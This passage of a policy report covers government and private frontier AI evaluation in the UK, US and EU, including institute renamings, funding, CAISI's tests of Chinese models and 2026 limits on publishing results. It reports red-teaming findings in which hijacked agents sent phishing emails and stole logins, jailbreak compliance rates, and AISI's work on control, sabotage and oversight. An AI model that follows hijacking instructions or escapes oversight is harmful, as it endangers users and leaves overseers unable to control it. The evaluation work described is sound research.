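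FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, leads the consortium that won that lot. The consortium has three years to produce risk models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The funding averages roughly €100,000 a year for each of the six organisations sharing the work. That would pay for about one specialist per organisation, but not for many human trials.

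One of the six, SecureBio, had already won a contract from CAISI to develop biological evaluations (SecureBio, 2026). Governments that share a supplier can end up using the same methods without any formal agreement. They can also end up with the same mistakes, so if SecureBio's tests miss a dangerous skill, both governments may miss it.

The AI Office is still working out who counts as a suitable evaluator. In July 2026 it showed experts from 19 organisations a plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It is also considering "embedded" evaluation, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a company's staff, documents and internal models over an extended period. The Commission's *Call for participants* invites proposals for a workshop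 on this in January 2027.

### California's lighter requirement

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, mainly requires disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise the results of those assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though the Act does not require them to use any.

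The law therefore creates more work for companies' own evaluation and compliance teams than for outside testers. It also requires developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards. This could be another way for NIST's voluntary guidance to influence company practice, though the law doesn't require any particular NIST test.

### Who pays private evaluators

Developers, governments and donors fund private evaluators. A developer that pays for a test can influence its timing, its scope and what the evaluator may publish, usually under a contract that outsiders never see. Donations avoid this conflict of interest, and METR has relied on them while declining payment from AI companies. But a donor can lose interest, and some charitable money comes partly from the industry, as with the AI Safety Fund, a collaboration between frontier developers and philanthropies.

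Government contracts give evaluators a customer other than the company whose model they are testing. In July 2025 DSIT, AISI's parent department, signed a £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK, a non-profit research group, for research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities. The contract is worth more than half as much as the EU's six-lot tender. *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations. That many bids is a good sign that a market exists, although a bid doesn't show that the bidder could do the work well.

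AISI has also paid for scrutiny of its own methods. In October 2025 it gave SaferAI, a French non-profit, a contract of about £64,000 to review how AISI assesses risk, according to DSIT's *Justification* (2025). There was no competition for the contract. SaferAI is also a member of FAR.AI's consortium for the EU.

The UK government hopes that AI "assurance", meaning services that check whether an AI system is safe and works as its supplier claims, will become an industry in its own right. In its 2025 assurance roadmap, the government aims to make this work more professional. An £11 million fund is meant to support new assurance technologies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help by supporting Inspect as a common tool and setting requirements for sensitive government uses. The national accreditation service could then certify firms that meet those requirements.

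Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government calculation that British AI assurance could be worth nearly £20 billion a year with the right policies, and a global projection as high as $276 billion by 2030. They put the British industry's present contribution at just over £1 billion a year and 12,500 jobs. All the full-time frontier evaluators in the world would fill only a few per cent of those jobs, so most of the forecast demand must be for checking ordinary AI products. The forecasts are therefore a poor guide to how much anyone will spend on testing frontier models.

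### The proposal for independent audits

Brundage and colleagues propose a larger role for private evaluators. In a frontier AI audit, outside experts would use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and check its practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole company, including its information security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions.

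They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor examines a particular system and relies heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 rely on progressively fewer assumptions, and at level 4 the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels, so they want governments, companies and philanthropies to fund the research needed to make those audits possible.

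They point to the shortage of expertise in government and doubt that governments can change their methods quickly enough. They also argue that even a well-staffed institute can't tell from testing a model whether thieves could steal its weights, or whether managers ignore warnings from their own safety staff. The test results may be out of date within weeks if the company changes the model, so they want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

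This is a persuasive case for looking beyond the model, but a weaker one for private auditors, who can't replace a government's secret knowledge of weapons and may depend on the companies they audit for income. To address this financial dependence, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a public-interest body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some contributors work for organisations that could expect to carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo, so they have relevant experience but also an interest in the outcome.

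Under the plan, governments would still need to create much of the demand. Among other measures, it recommends that governments require audits in public procurement, require developers that sell to them to carry insurance for AI risks, and give auditors legal protection for work done in good faith. Without such measures, a developer could decline a demanding audit or choose an easier one.

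## What changed in 2025 when the institutes moved from safety to security?

A government that pays for evaluations also chooses which risks they cover. In 2025 the UK and the US both changed their priorities and renamed their institutes. The UK's AISI dropped its work on bias and did more on crime, but most of its research continued. The US centre kept many of its methods and took on the new task of comparing American models with Chinese ones.

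### The British renaming

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). The new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

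Fortune (2025) reported that AISI was also dropping its work on AI-fuelled disinformation, but that was not in the announcement. AISI's large study of political persuasion came out in *Science* ten months later.

Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on discrimination by AI systems. Research on bias could therefore continue with public money, but probably without AISI's early access to models. AISI's test of career advice, in which a model steered teenagers towards different jobs depending on their parents' wealth, would be hard to justify under the new remit. A critic quoted by UKAuthority warned that the narrower scope could leave a range of harms unaddressed.

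The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group often critical of the AI industry, was instead concerned by AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which it took as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. Kyle described the joint work more narrowly, as assessing what advanced models could do in sciences with both civilian and military uses.

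The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Kyle also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He kept one subject that the word "security" might seem to exclude, the possibility that a model could become dangerous without anybody misusing it. Three months later, AISI's research agenda gave control and alignment a prominent place.

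On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services. The department responsible for testing Anthropic's models was now seeking the company's help with economic growth, which gave the department another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

### The American change

The US change took six months and began in January, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order. In February, Fortune discussed possible deep cuts at US AISI and pointed out that they would fit poorly with the views of the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing.

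In March, NIST changed its instructions to the outside researchers in its consortium. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) reports that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". Biometric Update goes further, reporting that NIST told scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. The difference matters because a list of skills mainly affects who joins and how they describe themselves, while a change of objectives affects what they study. A researcher could also respond to either change by deleting the word "fairness" from a proposal and running the same experiment. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that by April the campaign against ideological bias was raising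 questions about how NIST would study AI systems.

Lutnick turned US AISI into CAISI on 3 June, complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also compare American systems with those of "adversaries", track the adoption of foreign AI, and look for backdoors and foreign influence.

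A further task was to represent the US against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This is awkward for a measurement body, because evidence of a serious risk in an American model could help a foreign regulator justify regulating it.

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the plan's recognition that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". According to Cybersecurity Dive, the administration wanted CAISI to evaluate these risks with the developers, and wanted federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers for the work. CAISI also had to study Chinese frontier models and publish the results.

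Some research usually associated with safety returned as defence research. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, noted that the plan included a programme on interpretability (understanding how a model works internally), control and robustness. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency would lead it, so researchers could still get federal funding for this work, but from a military agency.

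### CAISI's test of DeepSeek

CAISI published its first major comparison of AI models on 30 September 2025. It tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies, so the new mission created some work for outside researchers.

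NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. It also reports that one American model was 35% cheaper on average for similar performance across 13 benchmarks.

The differences in security were larger. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's malicious instructions as agents running American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American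 models did.

A company that builds an agent on DeepSeek has good reason to worry about hijacking. The jailbreak result matters less for a determined criminal, who can download the model and remove its safeguards. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* had already made this point about open models, and CAISI gave a similar caution in a later assessment.

Lutnick said the evaluation showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests don't support a conclusion that broad, because they covered one company's models.

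### Criticisms of the comparison

Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, found that CAISI's scores for DeepSeek on several knowledge and reasoning benchmarks were close to the company's own. But they found CAISI's score for DeepSeek on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, far too low, and blamed weak scaffolding. CAISI later acknowledged that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators'. The comparison between DeepSeek and other models is unfair only if the weak scaffolding held DeepSeek back more than the others, which is possible.

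They also disputed CAISI's download counts. Popular models sometimes have spikes of more than 10 million downloads, and the ranking of companies depends on whether the analyst removes these spikes and which older models they include. CAISI had reported that downloads of DeepSeek models rose nearly 1,000% since January, but the number of users may have grown much more slowly.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who develops models without refusal training, called CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek a "political hit piece". Hartford objected that outsiders could not reproduce the private benchmarks and that CAISI had provided no evidence of backdoors or spyware. Hartford also claimed, wrongly, that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open models. The comparison included gpt-oss, which is open.

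Hartford also objects, more convincingly, that CAISI tested whether models repeated the Chinese government's narratives but did not test the American models for bias towards the US. The test can therefore show that DeepSeek's models favour Chinese official positions more than American models do, but not which models are more politically neutral overall.

### From DeepSeek to Kimi K2 and GLM-5.2

CAISI's later tests were more informative. In December 2025 it reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It tested the model for censorship in four languages and found that it agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

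CAISI called the model "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, especially in cyber and mathematics. Both models scored 40% on Cybench, which fits that description, but the new model did considerably better on CVE-Bench, another set of cyber tasks, solving 51% to DeepSeek's 37%.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in 2026, CAISI estimated how far the model trailed the American frontier. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ<sub>*i*</sub>, each task *j* has a difficulty δ<sub>*j*</sub>, and the model's chance of solving the task is:

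*p*<sub>*ij*</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>*i*</sub> − δ<sub>*j*</sub>)</sup>)

CAISI then put the abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time. CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old, while DeepSeek's own results had put it level with models only two months old.

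Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argued that three of the nine benchmarks produced most of the gap. The published scores support this, with DeepSeek V4 trailing GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on those three and by no more than seven on any of the others. One of the three was private to CAISI, and CAISI had estimated DeepSeek's score on another from a subset of the tasks. Brand and Lambert also cited an index from the research group Epoch AI, on which the usual gap is three to seven months.

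But on several of the other six benchmarks, both models scored above 90%, which leaves little room for a gap to appear. CAISI had also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. The larger problem is that the formula gives each model a single ability score. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a score in between, so the weight CAISI gives each subject affects how many months behind the model appears to be.

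CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Its first finding on DeepSeek's costs had been the opposite. The new result was unwelcome for an administration promoting American AI, which makes it good evidence that CAISI's staff were still reporting what they measured.

By July 2026 the format had changed again. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capabilities, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards, with no sections on censorship or cost. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. However, the model did not refuse any of ten test tasks that asked it to develop working cyber exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models.

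### AISI's measurement of the same gap

UK AISI measured the gap between open-weight and closed models to learn how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can download abilities that only closed models have today. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

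AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks and also tested it on simulated networks, including The Last Ones. The two institutes tested some of the same models, so readers can compare their estimates.

| Chinese model | Test | American model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
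| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The institutes agree closely on GLM-5.2's cyber abilities even though they used different tasks. Much of the apparent disagreement over the size of the gap seems to come from the choice of model and subject. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did no special elicitation for them.

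Cost may matter to attackers as much as the lag does. A run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although that helps only if DeepSeek sometimes succeeds.

UK AISI and CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. They published the results a week after its release and four days before Moonshot planned to make the weights public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, three months after Claude Mythos Preview first did so. Kimi K3 was much less reliable than the best American models, reaching step 17 on average against their 28.5, but a defender who had counted on a seven-month delay would still have been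 unprepared.

### Did only the name change?

Kyle said that AISI's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that its focus had been on security from the start. In the US, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls CAISI a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) argued instead that the US had turned from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The institutes' publications and their requests to researchers are better evidence of what changed than either view.

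| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's recruitment | A "startup inside the government" | Much the same pitch, plus a criminal misuse team |
| AISI's grants | Making society more resilient to AI | Safeguards, control and alignment |
| AISI's publications | Cyber, biology, agents, safeguards, and an early test of bias | Cyber, biology, safeguards, persuasion and sabotage |
| Skills NIST expected of partners | Included AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness | Those terms removed |
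| US publications | Misuse guidance, agent hijacking, and tests of Claude and o1 | Measurement guidance, agent hijacking, and tests of Chinese models |

In the UK, there is a strong case that AISI's work mostly continued as before. AISI still tells job candidates that it operates like a startup and offers them early access to leading models. It also kept researching AI's social effects, and its December 2025 trends report covered people's use of AI for emotional support. Its grants moved towards technical safety, but the renaming probably didn't cause this. AISI announced the 20 awards for social resilience two months after it changed its name, and it launched the fund for safeguards, control and alignment within weeks of the change, too soon to have planned it from scratch. Bias is the clear exception, because ministers explicitly ruled it out.

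The work on agent hijacking is the strongest evidence of continuity in the US. US AISI tested an agent running Claude in January 2025. CAISI ran hijacking tests on DeepSeek eight months later and had built a private hijacking benchmark by 2026. It also kept working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their safeguards. A specialist in agent security could have worked on much the same problems throughout.

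The US change substantially affected other researchers. It removed an official reason for fairness researchers to take part and created one for those who could build uncontaminated benchmarks or detect censorship in several languages. NIST also appears never to have finished its misuse guidance.

The published tests changed even more. US AISI's two joint reports in 2024 covered American models, but all five assessments described here covered Chinese ones. The last two came out in July 2026, a month after the administration halted publication of CAISI's model assessments. CAISI was still testing American models, but outside researchers could learn much more from it about DeepSeek's weaknesses than about OpenAI's.

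## What happened in 2026 when results were withheld and access was interrupted?

In 2026 the US government stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments and later asked developers to keep new models from AISI. An institute needs access to models to test them and permission to publish its results, and it controls neither. If it can't publish, it can still advise its own government, but other researchers can't check its results or compare them with their own.

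### How CAISI lost permission to publish

In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, but testing continued. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased leading models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. Only a handful of detailed public reports had come out of this work, so outsiders already could not see most of it. Later in May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed a section about the three agreements from its website without explanation.

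By then, the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed senior officials. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that gave the main role in cyber testing to other agencies. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before they release it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't require them to give this access or to get a licence or permit before releasing a model.

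A week later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported new limits on CAISI's work. In a letter of 26 June, Republican senator Budd (2026) cited the article and objected to the reported orders for CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He supported the NSA's involvement but argued that published findings help later researchers, and that CAISI's public tests had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

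CAISI also had little say in what the government did with test results. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision.

### Who runs which tests in the US

CAISI gets help from other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which US AISI set up in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists founding members including the Defense Department and its NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part, developing tests and red-teaming together. For example, CAISI can ask a weapons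 laboratory whether a model's answer about nuclear material is dangerous.

The June order set up a separate process for cyber testing, in which NIST is only consulted. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes how the work was divided that month.

| Body | Role in testing |
|---|---|
| NSA | Helps build the classified cyber benchmark and decides which models are "covered" |
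| Treasury and CISA | Build the benchmark with the NSA; Treasury also helps lead the voluntary framework for sharing models |
| CAISI | Tests models under its own agreements, including for cyber and biological risks, and advises on the benchmark |
| Energy Department laboratories | No role under the order, but they have the secure facilities and weapons expertise for classified tests |

These roles could still change. OpenAI argued that a civilian agency should run the evaluations. The NSA's AI Security Center already works with CAISI on some of them, so CAISI's researchers may be contributing to classified tests without any public sign. In the autumn, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

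By November CAISI had become CAISSI, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. According to the story, carried by ABC News, critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and prominence. Both could happen, leaving CAISSI better able to test models but less free to report what it found.

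### The August framework

In August the White House said it had finished the model-sharing framework on time, but it didn't publish the framework, so smaller developers could not read it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen a draft and sent joint comments. They asked the government not to interfere when developers compare versions of a model during development, and the White House agreed, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*.

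The framework reportedly leaves out open models. This is a serious gap, because the open Chinese model Kimi K3 had completed The Last Ones in July. An American open model with the same abilities would apparently be exempt from the review.

The review is voluntary, but the government is a large customer and controls exports, so a developer may not feel free to refuse. On 3 August, five Democratic senators called for a public framework. They asked which agencies would decide that a model was a security risk, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal.

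### Has CAISI started publishing again?

CAISI kept publishing some work, but its assessments of American models have apparently not resumed. ABC News's report on 8 November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" was too broad, since CAISI published tests of two Chinese models in July and released draft guidance later in November.

It is hard to tell what the order held back, because little about American models had been made public before it. CAISI may have been preparing to publish more, or the administration may have wanted to rule that out after Mythos Preview. Either way, researchers can still use the centre's methods, but they have very few of its results on the American models that most concern the government.

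AISI had no such restriction. On 8 June, the day before the *Wall Street Journal* article, AISI published a five-language benchmark that tests whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. Ten days later it released more of its evaluation software.

### The case for secrecy

Campus Technology points out that attackers could use a detailed cyber benchmark to measure and improve their own systems. Publishing a way past a model's safeguards before the developer has fixed the problem would help people misuse the model. Keeping benchmark tasks secret also keeps them out of developers' training data.

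These are good reasons to withhold tasks, attack methods and unfixed weaknesses, but weaker reasons to withhold scores. A criminal could use scores to choose a model, but could also choose by trying several, and AISI's long cyber runs cost less than $100 each on the models it priced in July. AISI already publishes scores from its cyber ranges while withholding sensitive details, so a government can release useful results without releasing everything.

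### The case against it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Suppose the secret benchmark has 50 independent tasks, and a model is covered if it solves at least 25. A model that solves 45% of such tasks on average would have about a 28% chance of reaching the threshold by luck. A developer that knew the number of tasks could point this out and ask for a longer test. But the NSA's director also decides when to share assessments, so the developer may learn only that its model is covered.

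Outsiders have been able to question CAISI's low coding score for DeepSeek and compare its estimate for GLM-5.2 with AISI's because those results were published. Nobody outside government can check a classified result in either way.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests a compromise in which federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the evaluation standards and the agencies would keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for income. This would probably catch many errors, but it wouldn't give university researchers a shared baseline, because they still couldn't see the scores.

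Secrecy also limits which researchers can do the work. The government still needs people to build and run classified tests, and a presidential memorandum issued alongside the June order calls for a reserve of vetted outside AI experts. But a doctoral student without a security clearance can't work on the NSA's benchmark, and a foreign researcher may never be able to.

Companies can withhold results too. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. The MP Liam Byrne raised the redactions with the prime minister in November, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). METR had unusually good access, but readers have to trust it for part of its conclusion.

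### The interruption of AISI's access

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly led much of the drafting of the June order. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story the next day. A US official said the aim was to secure American systems before developers shared models with partners.

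Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, saying the model was available only to a set of US organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access.

Even a rule that only puts the US first could prevent a thorough British test. If a developer finishes a model 40 days before launch and the US review takes the full 30, AISI has ten days left. Under its 2024 procedure, that is enough for automated tests but not for the expert red-teaming that might follow a worrying result. AISI could finish after launch, but the developer would then have to fix any weakness in a model people were already using.

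On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The two newspaper reports are 17 days apart, but the restriction may have lasted longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report. AISI received a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, so it regained at least some access.

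The lasting damage may be to AISI's planning. Its staff prepare tests before a model arrives. They now know that a foreign government can cut off their access to models by asking two companies, and that Britain has no legal means of restoring it.

### AISI's warning to the prime minister

Evaluators could fall behind even with full access. On 29 November, AISI's directors wrote in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They stressed their uncertainty but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read two passages from the letter to MPs on 30 November.

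The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, says faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks, and develop and test protections. AISI's Zero Energy range took five months to build. If models would normally take eight months to master a range like that, doubling the pace of progress would cut this to four, less than the time it took to build. Evaluators can use AI to build tests faster, but people still have to check that those tests measure the right thing.

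Burnham responded by offering AISI's help to companies and other countries. He also set out four principles, including that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) mentions a further £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. It doesn't specify how much is for testing, so it isn't yet clear how many evaluators the money will pay for.

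### What new laws would do to demand

By early December, Congress had not passed a law requiring tests of frontier models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals: the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Two House proposals from earlier in the year dealt more directly with CAISI and private auditors.

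| Proposal | What it would do | Likely effect on demand for evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Put CAISI into law and study whether to move it out of NIST | More secure jobs at CAISI, but few new ones |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | License private auditors and require frontier companies to have one | A steady market for auditors |
| FRONTIER Act | Set up federal evaluations without binding federal safety standards | More government testers, but less pressure on companies to meet a particular standard |
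| MONITOR Act | Require approval before the release of an advanced model | A test of every such model, probably to a tight deadline |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some of their models' actions | More full-time government evaluators, and more testing by developers who want to avoid lawsuits |

The MONITOR Act would probably increase demand the most, because a company could not release an advanced model until the government had enough evidence to approve it. It could also worsen the shortage of evaluators. If the regulator had to test several models at once, it might delay their release or approve them after hurried tests. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which would leave time to hire and train people.

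The draft Great American AI Act has a different weakness. As Transformer explained in July, companies would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. They might also choose a lenient auditor. By then the draft was unlikely to pass as a whole, largely because it would have overridden state laws, and its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

In September a coalition of campaign groups asked the Senate for binding standards and compulsory independent audits, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). One signatory, FAR.AI, runs evaluations and could expect to win some of the audit work.

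In October, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. The inspection power that ministers proposed that month would give AISI or another inspector a reason to hire more people and make it less dependent on the companies' goodwill. But companies might then be less willing to volunteer what the law did not require, such as early versions of a model or conversations with their own evaluators. The Prime Minister's Office did not mention the power when it described the cybersecurity bill on 30 November, so it is unclear whether ministers still plan to include it.

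The power would also have limits abroad. In September, it would have given Anthropic a legal reason to decline the White House's request. But if the US had used export controls instead, as it did in June, Anthropic could not have obeyed both governments and would probably have obeyed the US.

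## Did government demand narrow safety research to measurable misuse?

Critics of the institutes argue that government money and attention pulled AI safety research towards a few severe kinds of misuse, such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, because testers can measure them. They are making three claims: that the institutes' own work is mostly about misuse, that misuse took up a growing share of research elsewhere, and that other research shrank or never began because of the institutes.

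Each claim needs different evidence. A list of AISI's publications doesn't show what universities study, and one subject's share of research can grow without another subject shrinking. Suppose a field produces 20 papers on misuse and 80 on bias in one year, then 60 and 140 a few years later. Misuse has risen from 20% to 30% of the total, but the number of papers on bias has also grown, by 75%.

### What the critics object to

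The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, made the most detailed case in *Under the radar?* (2024). Its researchers interviewed 16 experts from AI developers, testing companies, universities and civil society in early 2024. The institute argued that testing a model in isolation cannot establish whether it is safe, because the harm depends on who uses it and for what.

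For example, a recruiter might use a language model to help choose between job candidates. A test of the model can show how often it recommends the wrong person, but not whether the recruiter would notice. To find that out, researchers would have to watch recruiters work with the model and measure how much its advice changed their decisions. The institute found very few tests of this kind.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) applied the argument to AISI. Drug regulators know roughly how patients will use a new medicine, but companies can build almost any product on a general-purpose model. The report called for AISI to test specific products with each sector's regulators, perhaps starting with tools the government was piloting. It also called for AISI and the regulators to have the power to block unsafe releases.

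A related objection is that easily scored harms crowd out others. One of the 16 experts said that testers checking whether a model helps with weapons at least know what to look for, while discrimination can take many forms. A standard bias test tells a model that a man and a woman were late for a board meeting and asks which of them was the secretary. A model can pass this test and still discriminate. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites research in which language models showed covert racism based on dialect, which a test for explicit racism could miss. People likely to suffer such harms could help design better tests, but they rarely take part, and independent evaluators said their clients had never asked to involve these people.

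Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a more radical criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, written for the AI Now Institute. Established safety engineering requires systems to meet a threshold for acceptable risk. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced these methods with vaguer ones shaped by speculative risks and a supposed arms race, which they call "safety revisionism". They fear governments will then approve military uses of AI on weak evidence. When the UK renamed its institute in 2025, the AI Now Institute called for evaluation that industry partnerships could not influence. AISI would struggle to meet that demand while it depends on companies for access.

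The Center for AI Policy, a group much closer to the institutes' own concerns, warned in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that AISI might neglect models that become dangerous without anyone misusing them. "Security" usually implies an attacker, but an AI system, like an aircraft or a nuclear plant, can fail without one. AISI's later work on sabotage and control suggests that it has not neglected such models.

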